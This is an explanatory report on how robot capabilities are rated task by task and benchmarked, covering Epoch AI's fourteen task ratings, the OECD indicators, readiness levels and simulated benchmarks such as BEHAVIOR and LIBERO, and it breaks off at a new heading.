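# Rating robots task by task, and using the ratings to forecast the automation of physical work

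## What does it mean to say that a robot can do a task?

Rating robots task by task means choosing one specific physical task, such as folding laundry or unloading boxes from a lorry, and recording how well the best available robot does it. These ratings are useful because companies show robots on video doing many things that the same robots cannot yet do reliably at work. Forecasting when robots will do some broad kind of physical labour has to start with judging what they can do now, which depends heavily on what "can" means.

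### Who is in control

Most robots in factories repeat a fixed program. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts the number of industrial robots in use at 5 million in 2025, with more than 600,000 installed that year. A typical one is a FANUC arm that welds the same joint on thousands of car frames. The research firm SemiAnalysis places these machines at "Level 0" on its scale of robot autonomy. They are strong, fast and precise, but they work only if every part is where the programmer assumed it would be.

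A person controls a teleoperated robot, often from a distance, typically by watching through its cameras and steering its arms. An autonomous robot perceives, decides and acts without a person controlling it. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), an assessment for the research organisation Epoch AI, rates only autonomous robots.

A programmed arm, a remote-controlled arm and an autonomous arm might all fold a towel in exactly the same way. The difference would show only if the towel lay somewhere else and nobody was there to help. Many autonomous robots still get help, however. An intervention is any moment when a person must help, correct, reset or take over from a robot during its task.

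### How a robot learns a task

A robot's policy is the learned program that turns its sensor readings into movements. In one common method, people teleoperate the robot through a task many times while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Training then adjusts a neural network until, given similar images, it produces similar movements. The other main method is practice in simulation, which runs thousands of times faster than practice in the physical world. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* explains that friction, soft materials and quirks of lighting are hard to simulate, so a policy that works in the simulator can fail outside it. Some companies combine the two methods. According to Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels* (2026), the French start-up Gobano Robotics starts with people's demonstrations of towel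 folding, has the policy practise in simulation and then moves it to the real robot.

A policy trained from scratch on one task can, at best, do only that task. A robot foundation model is a policy that developers first train on broad data (called pretraining) and then adapt to particular tasks. The most common kind is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which Anthropic describes as a pretrained policy that maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot-arm motions. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, built its first VLA, π0, on images and text from the internet, public collections of robot data, and its own recordings of dexterous work on eight different robots.

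Fine-tuning adapts the pretrained model by training it further on data from one task or place. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) gives an idea of how much each stage contributes. The company fine-tuned a later model on everyday challenges proposed by the roboticist Benjie Holson, such as using a door key and turning a sock inside out. Most tasks took under nine hours of data. The sock task took 176 successful demonstrations, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026). The fine-tuned models completed the whole task in 52% of attempts on average and averaged 72% on task progress, a score that gives partial credit for the steps completed. An ordinary vision-language model that the company fine-tuned without the pretraining on robot data completed none of the tasks and averaged 9% progress.

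Generalist, a competitor, reported a similar gap in April 2026 on three jobs: servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. Models trained from scratch succeeded 19% of the time on average, while pretrained models of the same generation succeeded 64% of the time. The company's next model, GEN-1, reached 99% with about one hour of robot data per task. The companies ran all these tests themselves, but pretrained models did better in each, and the size of the gap is hard to explain by chance.

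A zero-shot test puts a robot in a new setting with no further training for that setting. "New" can refer to the place, the objects or the task, so a robot can be tested zero-shot in an unfamiliar house even after months of training on the chore it does there.

### Six meanings of "can fold a shirt"

The claim that a robot can fold a shirt can mean at least six things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

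The weakest claim is that a robot has folded a shirt once, on video. Even then, a person may have been controlling it. In January 2024 Elon Musk posted footage of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, folding a shirt at a table. About half an hour later he added that Optimus "cannot yet do this autonomously" (The Independent, *Musk’s video of Tesla robot folding shirts has people questioning*). New Atlas' *Busted* pointed out that the operator's glove was poking into the frame.

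A stronger claim is that the robot folds a shirt nine times in ten in the laboratory. According to Rivière and Denain, Physical Intelligence reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. Performance depends on the garment and its starting state as well as on the robot. A T-shirt that starts inside out takes the robot about twenty times as long as it takes a person. Even at 95% success, someone would have to refold about two T-shirts from a basket of forty.

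A robot may also have to fold shirts it has not handled before, or work in homes it has not been in. Transfer means success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. In April 2026 Generalist showed a robot folding 86 T-shirts in a row without intervention, while Physical Intelligence had earlier shown one folding 50 novel items in a new home. The newsletter *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2* called these "different things" and said that handling novelty was probably more impressive.

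Claims about unseen homes have since multiplied, but they are hard to compare. Sunday Robotics says that its robot folds laundry zero-shot in unseen homes with 99% success, on garments from baby clothes to 8XL shirts, though humanoid.guide notes that the company ran the evaluation itself. According to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, reported 56% success when its robots folded towels and put them away, made beds and tidied living rooms in 30 unfamiliar homes. We can't tell from the two percentages which robot is better, because folding a garment is a shorter job than folding towels and putting them away, and Figure counted a task as a success only if the robot completed all of it.

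The fifth reading adds that the robot must work at a useful speed. Cycle time is the time a robot or a worker takes to do one unit of a repeated task. A robot from DYNA Robotics, another start-up, folds roughly 40 shirts an hour, or one every 90 seconds. Popular Science gives about two minutes an item for Isaac, a laundry robot from the Californian company Weave Robotics. These speeds may be fine for a household that leaves the robot running while everyone is out, but a commercial laundry might find them too slow. The laundry would also want to know what the reported time includes. When Generalist reported 12 seconds to fold a box, it started counting only when the robot touched the box in order to fold it.

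Last, the robot might fold shirts all day without help. DYNA's robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with no interventions and a 99.4% success rate, or about five failures. Gobano claims an 18-hour shift in a French industrial laundry at 99.5% success and 68% of a human worker's throughput. But shirts, unlike napkins and towels, are not flat or uniform. Weave's robots fold customers' mixed clothing in a San Francisco laundromat, but remote specialists still step in. Physical Intelligence (2026), which supplies the model, tracks interventions per load and the share of time that the robot runs on its own.

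Five dimensions cover most of what separates these readings:

- Success rate is the share of attempts in which the robot completes the whole task to a stated standard.
- Speed is the robot's cycle time, usually set against a person's.
- Transfer has no single number; a claim about it has to state what was new.
- Need for interventions can be a count per hour or per load, or the share of time that a person was in control.
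- Cost covers the machine and everything needed to keep it working.

PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026) lists Weave's Isaac 1 at $7,999, or $449 a month, compared with $20,000 for Neo, a humanoid from the company 1X. According to Understanding AI, the purchase price has historically been well under half the total cost of deploying a robot.

A company can often improve one dimension at the expense of another. When Gobano's robot can't fold a towel, it puts the towel back on the heap and tries again later, which keeps its success rate up but takes extra time. A remote helper can rescue nearly every failed fold but has to be paid. A success rate is therefore of limited use to a buyer without the speed and the number of interventions.

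Even a full day's run does not establish field reliability, which is how often a robot works without failure or intervention in real service over long periods. A robot in a customer's building may be there only for a pilot, which is real work in a limited place or scope. Production deployment is regular commercial work that meets the site's quality and safety standards.

### Why people misjudge robots

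Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Understanding AI that people, himself included, are poor judges of what is impressive in robotics. He said that robots can do acrobatics, which are very hard for a person, but that picking up a Coke can is very difficult for a robot. A person who can do a backflip can also pick up a drink, so a robot that does backflips looks as if it could easily tend a bar.

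Machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as playing chess, and bad at what people find easy, such as picking up a chess piece. This general pattern is called Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University. Popular Science's *Why advanced robots still struggle with simple tasks* (2024) traces it to his 1988 book.

Physical Intelligence offers an evolutionary explanation for why people are surprised that these tasks are hard for robots. Human ancestors handled objects every day and almost never did calculus, so people can handle a greasy pan without apparent effort. Because they don't know consciously how they do it, they can't program the skill or write it down, and text on the web contains little of it for a model to learn from. The roboticist Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, attributes the difficulty itself to perception, control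 and physics. Cameras misread scenes, and arms get out of sync with cameras. To illustrate the physics, Goldberg describes a robot that pushes a bottle across a table with the same force in the same way each time. The bottle always stops in a slightly different place, partly because of microscopic bumps in the table's surface.

Dancing and running avoid much of this. Brian Machado, who heads the robotics company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that "the floor doesn't do anything." A shirt, by contrast, stretches, wrinkles and flops over on itself as soon as a gripper lifts it. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, while the fastest robot the year before took more than 20. That shows remarkable progress in legs, motors and balance, but it is very weak evidence that robots can handle shirts.

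### What a video can hide

Video makes the misjudgement worse, even when all the footage is real. Clips of robots tidying bedrooms often run at up to ten times real time, and Rivière and Denain could only estimate how slowly one robot put earphones into their case, because the playback speed kept changing. Most robot videos are also short and heavily edited, with cuts that remove pauses and failures, so Rivière and Denain give Figure credit for an uncut hour-long video of a humanoid handling packages.

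Companies also choose which takes to show. Someone who watched one successful take of each of Holson's challenges would not guess that the policies failed about half the time, though Physical Intelligence reported the 52% figure in its text. The choice of tasks is harder to check. Generalist concedes that not every task it attempted reached 99%, and *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2* asks whether most of them did or only one in five.

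Somebody may do part of the robot's job by putting the objects back in a convenient position before each attempt, and these resets are easy to miss. In January 2026 the electronics company LG showed its home robot CLOiD folding a towel in 30 seconds, but a handler had already laid the towel out, and the robot could not take one from a hamper. Some companies now label their footage. Generalist marks clips with the playback speed and the words "fully autonomous", which at least gives viewers a definite claim to hold the company to.

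Remote operation is the hardest thing to spot, and in the best-known case it fooled people at the event. On 10 October 2024, at a Tesla event on the Warner Bros. lot in Burbank, Optimus robots poured drinks and played rock, paper, scissors with guests. Musk told the audience that Optimus was "not a canned video". Within days Bloomberg reported, in *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (Los Angeles Times, 2024), that employees elsewhere had overseen many of the interactions. The robots had used artificial intelligence to walk by themselves. According to one of the report's unnamed sources, Musk had asked for the robots only about three weeks earlier, too late to get the software ready. One Optimus bartender told a guest that it was "assisted by a human", but Musk did not mention this help in his webcast remarks, and Fortune (2025) later observed that Tesla had not advertised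 it. Gene Munster, a technology investor who attended, said that he had been "fooled".

The evening still showed that the robot's arms and hands were good enough to serve a drink when a person controlled them, and apparently that the walking policy could cope with a crowd. It provided no evidence about whether a policy could tend a bar.

Companies can be open about remote operation. 1X tells buyers that Neo will arrive with basic autonomy and that they can schedule a remote expert for unfamiliar or complicated chores, as Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports. An owner who comes home to folded laundry will still need 1X's records to find out how much of the job the robot did alone.

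## How are robots rated task by task, and what did the 2026 ratings find?

Rating robots requires judging each task from videos, company figures and a handful of deployments. Rivière and Denain did this for fourteen tasks in their Epoch AI report of 10 February 2026. Five are industrial, six are household chores, and three are navigation tasks, in which the robot mainly has to get somewhere.

### How a task gets its rating

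Rivière and Denain picked tasks that matter economically, that use skills useful in other jobs, and that enough robots have attempted for performance to be judged. Plugging in a computer's cables, for example, resembles many other kinds of cable assembly. They included folding laundry and cleaning the kitchen because these are the chores consumers most want robots to do.

Each task has a written description that a robot must meet to pass. To pass at assembling furniture, a robot must build something comparable to IKEA's NORDKISA dressing table without having trained on that model, and it may take up to four times as long as an average person. A laundry robot may take up to ten times as long as a person, and its folding only has to look satisfactory to an average person. A food delivery must cover at least 500 metres.

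Each task is rated on the best robot for it, whether that is a humanoid, a fixed arm, a wheeled cart or a drone. The rating is based on four kinds of evidence: reliability (how often the robot succeeds and how it fails), speed relative to a person, cost and operating constraints, and transfer. Known interventions are also mentioned, but not under a separate heading.

No formula combines these into a score. The authors weigh what they have and place the task at one of five stages:

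- Early research stage: robots have shown only fragments of the task, and its core capabilities remain unproven even in controlled settings.
- Significant limits in lab: robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints, and are not close to being useful in the real world.
- Validated in lab: robots have shown most of the required capabilities in controlled environments with reasonable reliability, so a company could consider deploying them.
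- Pilot deployment: robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or scope.
- Production deployment: robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value, and meet the safety and quality thresholds of the field.

These are the ratings as of February 2026, from the lowest stage to the highest.

| Task | Domain | Stage | Evidence that weighed most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook simple meals | Household | Early research | Robots grill meat or make a sandwich, but none learns new recipes from a few demonstrations |
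| Assemble IKEA furniture | Industrial | Early research | One robot positions planks while a person does the screwing |
| Connect cables inside a PC case | Industrial | Significant limits in lab | Robots plug in cables only where the ports are easy to reach |
| Insert small objects precisely | Industrial | Significant limits in lab | Robots handle keys, earphones and laces slowly, with no transfer to other items |
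| Water plants | Household | Significant limits in lab | A humanoid waters plants but spills water and wets the leaves |
| Clean a kitchen | Household | Significant limits in lab | Different robots load dishwashers and wipe counters, but none does the whole job |
| Take out the trash | Household | Significant limits in lab | No robot has lifted the bag out of an indoor bin or closed it |
| Sort packages on a conveyor | Industrial | Validated in lab | One humanoid worked for an hour at about 95% accuracy |
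| Fold basic laundry | Household | Validated in lab | Robots fold simple items well, but commercial work covers only towels and napkins |
| Tidy a bedroom | Household | Validated in lab | One company's robots do every part of the job in unseen homes, often not at the first try |
| Transport a person in a building | Navigation | Pilot | Wheelchairs carry passengers at Narita Airport, and hospital robots change floors |
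| Deliver food | Navigation | Pilot | Robots serve paying customers in small zones of a few cities |
| Pick and place varied items | Industrial | Production | Robots work in Amazon and Gap warehouses |
| Manoeuvre underwater | Navigation | Production | Several submersibles do commercial inspections |

### Four ratings worked through

In the cable task, a robot must connect at least three types of cable inside a desktop computer's case, with the other components already mounted, and the computer must then boot. No robot has attempted it, but several have done easier versions. A robot running Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 plugged power, USB and network cables into a computer's front panel and unplugged them. A research team's robot inserted four types of connector with 100% success, taking 27 seconds for each, though the connectors were rigid. The most advanced example is from the Chinese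 battery maker CATL, whose humanoids insert connectors on cables that twist and sag into battery packs, reportedly with 99% reliability and at human speed.

In all of these cases the robot could easily reach the port. Inside a PC case, the arm has to fit into a cramped space, work with a poor view and route the cable through narrow gaps, so Rivière and Denain chose "significant limits in lab". If they had defined the task as plugging connectors into battery packs on a production line, they might have given it a pilot rating or better because of CATL's robots.

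Package sorting was rated "validated in lab", based almost entirely on Figure's uncut hour-long video. The humanoid distinguished plastic packages from cardboard boxes, moved the boxes quickly and roughly, and spread the soft packages out so that a scanner could read their barcodes. It sometimes struggled but recovered without long stoppages, and it was about four times slower than an average worker. That seems too slow for the task description, which asks for performance good enough to replace a worker at that position, but the robot plausibly meets the lower standard of "validated in lab". The authors knew of no real deployment, so they could not rate the task higher.

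Cooking got the lowest rating even though robots already cook in restaurants. Chefs, one of them with two Michelin stars, use a robot called Zippy to cook meat on a hot plate at roughly 60% of human speed, after people have peeled and cut the ingredients. Other robots have made an omelette, a peanut butter sandwich and a pan of shrimp. But the task description requires a robot to make a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, and then learn new recipes of the same kinds from fewer than ten demonstrations each. For example, a robot that can make spaghetti bolognese should quickly learn to make carbonara. No robot had made the pasta or the salad, apart from specialised machines such as the Thermomix, and nobody had tried to teach a robot new recipes this way.

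Rivière and Denain compare cooking with furniture assembly, which has the same rating based on much less evidence. The best furniture robot, from Berkeley, holds one type of plank in place while a person drives all the screws, and the last plank has special handles to make it easier to grip. They acknowledge that there are more demonstrations of cooking, but they rate the two tasks the same because cooking, as they define it, requires everything that furniture assembly does and also requires the robot to generalise from a few examples.

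Picking varied items is the only handling task in production. The robot must move objects that range widely in weight and fragility with over 99% reliability. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks items from storage pods and stows them in compartments at close to human speed, including both books and bags of Skittles. It calls a person in the rare cases where it can't handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy cardboard boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, but an employee must first bring it to the right place. It costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000.

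The "Production" rating is probably right for warehouse picking in general, but for the full range of items in the task description, the case for it depends on combining two robots, Vulcan and Stretch. Vulcan handles the required variety, but Amazon still officially classed it as a beta a year before the ratings. Stretch is fully on the market, but it unloads boxes and does not handle bags of sweets. The authors also write that the robots work "among humans", although they report that Vulcan operates in a zone without people.

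### Controlled or forgiving settings

All three navigation tasks reached at least the pilot stage, but only one of the eleven object-handling tasks did. Rivière and Denain conclude that autonomy works where the setting is controlled or forgiving.

Navigation tolerates larger errors than handling objects does. A robot can cross a room ten centimetres off course and still arrive, but if it reaches ten centimetres to the side of a glass, it will miss the glass or knock it over. A moving robot also has few contact forces to manage, and what it learns in simulation carries over better to the real world. This is why a submersible can inspect pipes in open water, even though nobody controls that environment. Warehouse work tolerates less error, but the owner can arrange the shelves to suit the robot and keep them that way. Homes are harder because chores demand precision and the furniture, dishes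 and clothes keep changing.

This explanation came after the ratings and allows two different reasons for success, so fourteen tasks can't test it very well. Still, it usefully predicts that robots will start to do the fixed, uniform version of a job commercially before the varied version. The laundry evidence fits, since DYNA's robots fold towels for commercial clients while folding clothes of every kind remains harder.

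The authors call transfer the bottleneck between demonstrations and deployment, and they advise against assuming it unless it has been explicitly shown. In the small-object task, for example, Physical Intelligence's robot turned its key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those particular locks. A robot that opens only one door is of little use, but one that works in only one warehouse can still be very useful because the warehouse has thousands of items to move.

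Among the household tasks, only laundry and bedroom tidying had good evidence of transfer. Physical Intelligence trained its tidying policy on data from about 104 homes, and in unfamiliar homes the policy performed nearly as well as a comparison model trained in those homes. Both tasks are still rated below the airport wheelchairs, whose transfer to new buildings is largely untested, so transfer can't be the bottleneck everywhere. Lack of transfer limits robots in homes, on construction sites and in other places that nobody can arrange around them, but Rivière and Denain themselves accept that some factories and warehouses don't need transfer.

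They see robot foundation models as the most promising remedy. In one of the larger comparisons, the Toyota Research Institute ran 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, and its fine-tuned pretrained model matched or beat single-task policies on nearly every task. But purpose-built systems already work well on the simpler tasks that robots do commercially, so the contribution of foundation models is easier to see in the middle of the table, in laundry and tidying, than at the top.

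The paper treats speed as a smaller problem. Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but this matters little in an empty house, and in industry they can work 20 hours a day. However, 20 hours is only two and a half eight-hour shifts, so the longer day can make up for a robot being at most two and a half times slower than a person. A robot at a quarter of human speed, such as Figure's package sorter, would do only five hours of human work in that time, less than one worker does in a single shift.

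### How much weight the ratings can bear

A rating depends heavily on what counts as completing the task. Cooking would move up at least one stage if the task were to grill meat that someone else had prepared. Watering plants is rated above cooking because a robot has gone through the whole task, from picking up the can to pouring, though some of the water went on the leaves and the floor. The stages therefore measure how close robots are to doing a task as described and do not rank chores by difficulty.

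The authors publish every description, so a reader who disagrees with a pass mark can apply a different one to the same evidence. This addresses most of the problem, but not cases where the authors apply the stages unevenly. They rated plant watering above the early research stage because robots had attempted all of its core components. They gave taking out the trash the same rating, even though robots had not attempted all of its core components, because they consider it a simpler and narrower task than cooking or furniture assembly. By the definitions alone, taking out the trash could have gone in the lowest stage.

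The choice of tasks also limits what the totals mean. Four of the fourteen tasks are in pilots or production, but this doesn't mean that robots can do 29% of physical work. Rivière and Denain left out tasks with too little evidence, many of which robots probably can't do at all. They also gave no separate rating to self-driving cars or autonomous mining trucks, which are among the most mature uses of autonomy. The first omission probably raises the share of tasks in pilots or production and the second lowers it, but the ratings don't show which effect is larger. Rivière and Denain don't calculate a share of physical work, and their fourteen cases are more useful as a guide to what makes a task hard.

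Companies with something to sell supply much of the evidence, often as video. The authors discount some of it. They give no credit for 1X's demonstration of plant watering because it did not appear to be autonomous, and they are sceptical of a Chinese firm's reports of robot embroidery because only commercial videos support them. Independent testing would be better, but it is expensive. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that a tester needs either large-scale simulation or real robots, and that with real robots somebody has to reset the scene after each attempt.

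The highest ratings have a different weakness, because some of their reliability figures are inferred. The figure for warehouse picking, over 99% and possibly 99.9%, comes from interviews with roboticists. No official figures were found for underwater vehicles, so their reliability, "well above 99%", is inferred from years of commercial use. The high reliability of the airport and hospital robots is inferred in the same way.

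Continued use is good evidence that a robot is worth having. A company can stage a video, but it is much harder to get several customers to keep paying for years for a machine that doesn't work. Continued use is weaker evidence of a particular success rate. A robot that fails once in 20 attempts may still pay for itself if failures do little harm and a member of staff is nearby. Delivery robots occasionally get stuck in the middle of the road and remain in service. The wheelchairs at Narita may be following predetermined routes, so their record might be weak evidence of how well they would navigate for themselves.

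No single robot holds all the top ratings. The best picker is an arm that stays almost in one place, and the best underwater inspector is a small submersible. Even within one task, the evidence can come from several machines. One robot loads the dishwasher and another scrubs the pan, and no single machine has shown everything needed to take a passenger through a building. This hardly matters for most commercial purposes, because a warehouse's picking arm doesn't have to inspect pipelines. It matters much more in a home, where few people would buy a separate robot for each chore. Anyone who reads the household ratings as a description of one available robot will overestimate it.

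### The OECD's capability levels

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, rates the abilities behind tasks rather than the tasks themselves. Its AI Capability Indicators, released in beta on 3 June 2025, rate AI on nine human abilities, including language, vision and creativity. Each scale runs from level 1, problems that AI solved long ago, to level 5, full human ability. Two of the scales concern robots: manipulation, which means handling objects, and robotic intelligence, which means combining perception, movement and reasoning to act independently.

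According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a modern economy has thousands or tens of thousands of work tasks, most of which mix several skills. A few basic abilities are easier to track over time than all those tasks. They might also help assess robots on tasks that none has tried, which task-by-task ratings can't cover. A group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the indicators for these abilities, using tests where they existed and their own judgement elsewhere.

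The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates robots at level 2 on both its manipulation and robotic intelligence scales, as of November 2024. On the manipulation scale, a level 2 robot can pick toy blocks off a table and put them in a container. It can handle some clutter and some soft materials, but it struggles with slippery or elastic objects and tight spaces. Typical tasks at higher levels are setting a table for a meal (level 3), unloading a dishwasher (level 4) and helping a person dress (level 5). On the robotic intelligence scale, level 2 robots carry out well-defined tasks in places that vary only a little, as delivery robots do. To reach level 3, they would have to carry out multi-step tasks and work with people reliably.

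The OECD acknowledges that the evidence for these levels is thin. Its manipulation expert identified 11 benchmark tasks that covered the lower levels, but found no benchmarks that cover levels 4 or 5 comprehensively. For robotic intelligence, the experts reached a consensus through a literature review, workshops and interviews. The OECD warns that many researchers may disagree with the results.

The OECD's experts and Rivière and Denain agree on the main point, that robots do well in structured settings and badly in changing ones, but their scales are hard to match in detail. For instance, one video of Figure's humanoid loading and unloading a dishwasher would not change the OECD's rating, though the task seems to fit level 4. The OECD requires systems to show most of a level's aspects "consistently and reliably". Figure's robot left out small cutlery, and the company had not shown it in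 other kitchens.

A single number per ability is also coarse. The managers of a laundry or an electronics factory can't tell from a level of 2 for manipulation which of their jobs a robot could take on first, and the level may not change for years while robots take over particular jobs within it. The OECD planned its first update for early 2026. Nobody can know how sensitive the scale is to progress until at least one level has been revised.

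### Technology readiness levels

NASA's technology readiness levels, a much older scale than the Epoch ratings, measure how close an idea is to a working product. They run from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where the complete system has worked successfully in actual use. At level 6, a team has demonstrated a prototype in a relevant environment, and at level 7, in the kind of place where it is meant to work. Very roughly, levels 6 and 7 lie between Epoch's "validated in lab" and "pilot" stages.

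In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026) tried to measure three robots at levels 6 and 7 in Germany. A humanoid called Pepper recommended books in a public library, an Angsa robot picked up cigarette butts and bottle caps in a park, and an Adlatus robot swept a pedestrian underpass. The teams that deployed the robots proposed their own metrics, and a panel of outside specialists and project leaders refined them. Between 2023 and 2025 the panel watched each robot first in a controlled setting and then in public.

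Even one robot's results are hard to interpret. Pepper scored 35.7% on a conversation checklist in the laboratory and 43.18% in the library, but each figure comes from a single scored conversation, so the difference is very weak evidence of improvement. The underpass robot removed all ten coffee spills and nine of ten pieces of paper in its controlled test. In the public test, it cleaned slightly more floor per minute but spread the coffee around, so whether it did better or worse depends on the metric.

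The park robot's result depends heavily on what the tester counts. In a 41-minute run on a public lawn in Munich, it collected 16 of the 23 pieces of litter the panel had planted. It missed most of the others because it steered around people, and some bottle caps were stuck in the grass. An internal project report credited the robot with 219 items in the same run, but that count included litter already on the lawn and some rotten leaves that the software had mistaken for cigarette butts. The larger number gives a better idea of the workload in a real park, but only the planted litter gives a success rate, because nobody knew how much other litter there was.

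Memmesheimer and colleagues concluded that they could not directly compare the three cases numerically. All three robots were at roughly the same readiness level, yet one struggled to finish a conversation about books and another swept up broken glass without difficulty. A readiness level mainly reflects how realistic the setting of a robot's demonstration was, so a buyer still has to find out how well the robot performed there.

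The researchers recommend a shared procedure for choosing and documenting metrics, and they would directly compare only cases that are similar enough. They also treat safety as a separate requirement, which good results elsewhere cannot offset. Their panel tested the park robot's camera with a hiking pole, the thin chrome leg of a charcoal grill, and dummies the size of a five-year-old child. The camera failed to detect the grill leg in at least one test. Rivière and Denain have no separate heading for safety and mention it only in their definition of the production stage. A robot could therefore reach their pilot stage, operating among members of the public, even if no one had published a test of this kind.

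## What do benchmarks and challenge lists show?

The Epoch ratings rely on evidence that each company produced using its own objects and definition of success. A benchmark is a set of tasks with common rules and scoring, which lets researchers compare policies from different developers. Many robot benchmarks run in simulation, and some use real robots at several sites. The roboticist Benjie Holson has published lists of challenge tasks for anyone to attempt. The same percentage can mean very different things from one test to another.

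### How a simulated trial works

NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* points out that real-world testing is expensive, slow and hard to reproduce. Simulation is therefore better suited to large tests, and researchers have built many of them. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) catalogues 160 benchmarks for evaluating robots.

One of the newest benchmarks is RobotWorld (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which has 84 simulated tasks, including handling objects, driving and flying. Each trial starts from a prescribed position. The model controlling the robot receives an instruction and camera images and sends back a command, such as a set of joint angles. The simulator computes the result and returns new images. This repeats until the task ends or the model reaches its step limit.

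A separate program then checks whether the robot has met the task's conditions, regardless of whether the model reports that it has finished. This program can use information about the scene that the model never receives. Yang and colleagues found that models sometimes stopped because they mistook an unfinished task for a finished one. In other trials the arm reached the right place but lost the object on the way.

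RobotWorld's simulated physics pauses while the model reasons, so a model can spend a minute working out how to intercept a moving object without the object moving any further. Success in RobotWorld therefore shows that a model can choose suitable movements, but not that it can choose them quickly enough in a real kitchen, where objects keep moving while it reasons.

Most robot benchmarks also leave out safety, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of AI. An exception is ResponsibleRobotBench, where a robot must complete a task and deal safely with hazards such as fire or electricity. The best of five models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, had a safe success rate of 64%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this is weak evidence about newer models.

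### RLBench and BEHAVIOR-1K

Stanford HAI reports very different success rates on two simulated robotics benchmarks. On RLBench, the best method succeeded in 89.4% of attempts, up from about 48% for the best method in 2022. On BEHAVIOR-1K, the best team completed the whole task in 12.4% of attempts.

RLBench tasks are short, such as picking up an object or stacking items. BEHAVIOR-1K has 1,000 household activities, which its designers chose by asking people what they wanted robots to help with. BEHAVIOR (2025) used 50 of them, as full-length tasks, for its 2025 challenge. The robot had to move around a simulated house, use both arms and carry out a long series of steps. BEHAVIOR's *Past Events* reports that the training material was 10,000 teleoperated demonstrations totaling more than 1,200 hours.

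| | RLBench | BEHAVIOR challenge, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Simulation | Simulation |
| Number of tasks | 18 | 50 |
| Type of task | Short manipulation | Full-length household chore |
| Demonstrations per task | 100 | 200 on average |
| Best full-task success | 89.4% | 12.4% |

The BEHAVIOR teams had about twice as many demonstrations per task, so a shortage of demonstrations can't fully explain the gap. Length probably matters more. A BEHAVIOR demonstration lasts about seven minutes on average, and the robot can ruin the chore at any point. If a chore had 19 steps and the robot had an independent 89.4% chance of completing each one, it would finish the chore only about 12% of the time. Length alone could therefore produce a gap this large, but real steps vary in difficulty and affect each other, so this calculation doesn't prove that length is the explanation.

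A long chore also requires the robot to track its progress. The winning team, Robot Learning Collective, started from the design of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model and added a component that tracks the current stage of the task.

BEHAVIOR ranks teams by a Q-score, its own measure of task progress. If a robot had to put four cups in a cupboard and managed three, it would get most of the credit on the Q-score but none for full-task success. The winners' Q-score was 26%, about twice their full-task success rate.

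The choice of measure can change how teams rank. BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard* (2025) shows that on the public validation set, a team from NVIDIA completed the whole chore in 14.4% of attempts and Robot Learning Collective in 11.2%. But Robot Learning Collective had the higher Q-score, 26% against 18%. On the separate held-out test, which produced the 12.4% figure, Robot Learning Collective led on both measures.

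Ticong (2026) presented this result in the press as a claim about real robots, writing in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* that robots "still fail roughly 88% of household tasks." But the test used only simulated robots. The 12.4% is also the best team's result on 50 chosen chores, not an average for robots or a share of all household tasks. More accurately, in late 2025 the best policy in the challenge completed about one in eight attempts at long household chores in simulation.

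Ticong also presents the two scores as a contrast between the laboratory and the living room. Since both come from simulation, the difference between them can't measure how much performance drops when a robot leaves the laboratory. A real robot might do much better than 12.4% at one chore its developers had concentrated on, or worse where the simulator makes objects too easy to grip.

The result is also getting old. The latest entry on BEHAVIOR's leaderboard is from 17 November 2025, well before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026), general-purpose models with suitable supporting software matched or beat task-specific policies on many robot benchmarks within weeks of that release. The leaderboard has no later entries to show whether these models can also finish BEHAVIOR's long chores.

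### When a score rises but the robot is no better

Even a near-perfect score may reflect a weakness in the test. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) audited five simulated benchmarks in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* On one, LIBERO, they tested a tiny model with 90 million parameters and no component for reading the instruction. It scored at or near the best published result. A high score on LIBERO is therefore not evidence that a policy understands its instructions, presumably because the scene itself shows what the task is.

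The audit also found that most reported gains on LIBERO were too small to be shown to be statistically significant. When researchers keep developing methods against the same fixed test, scores can rise because the methods suit that test better, with little improvement elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues call this creeping overfitting. LIBERO and another benchmark, CALVIN, failed several of the checks. RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 failed fewer but appear much less often in recent claims of progress.

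RLBench was not among the five, so the audit does not show that its rise from 48% to 89.4% is illusory. However, Stanford HAI notes that earlier methods tended to do worse when testers rotated the objects more freely, while the current leader, EquAct, reports better results under those conditions. A forecaster who extrapolated the standard score would miss this difference.

### Blind comparisons on real robots

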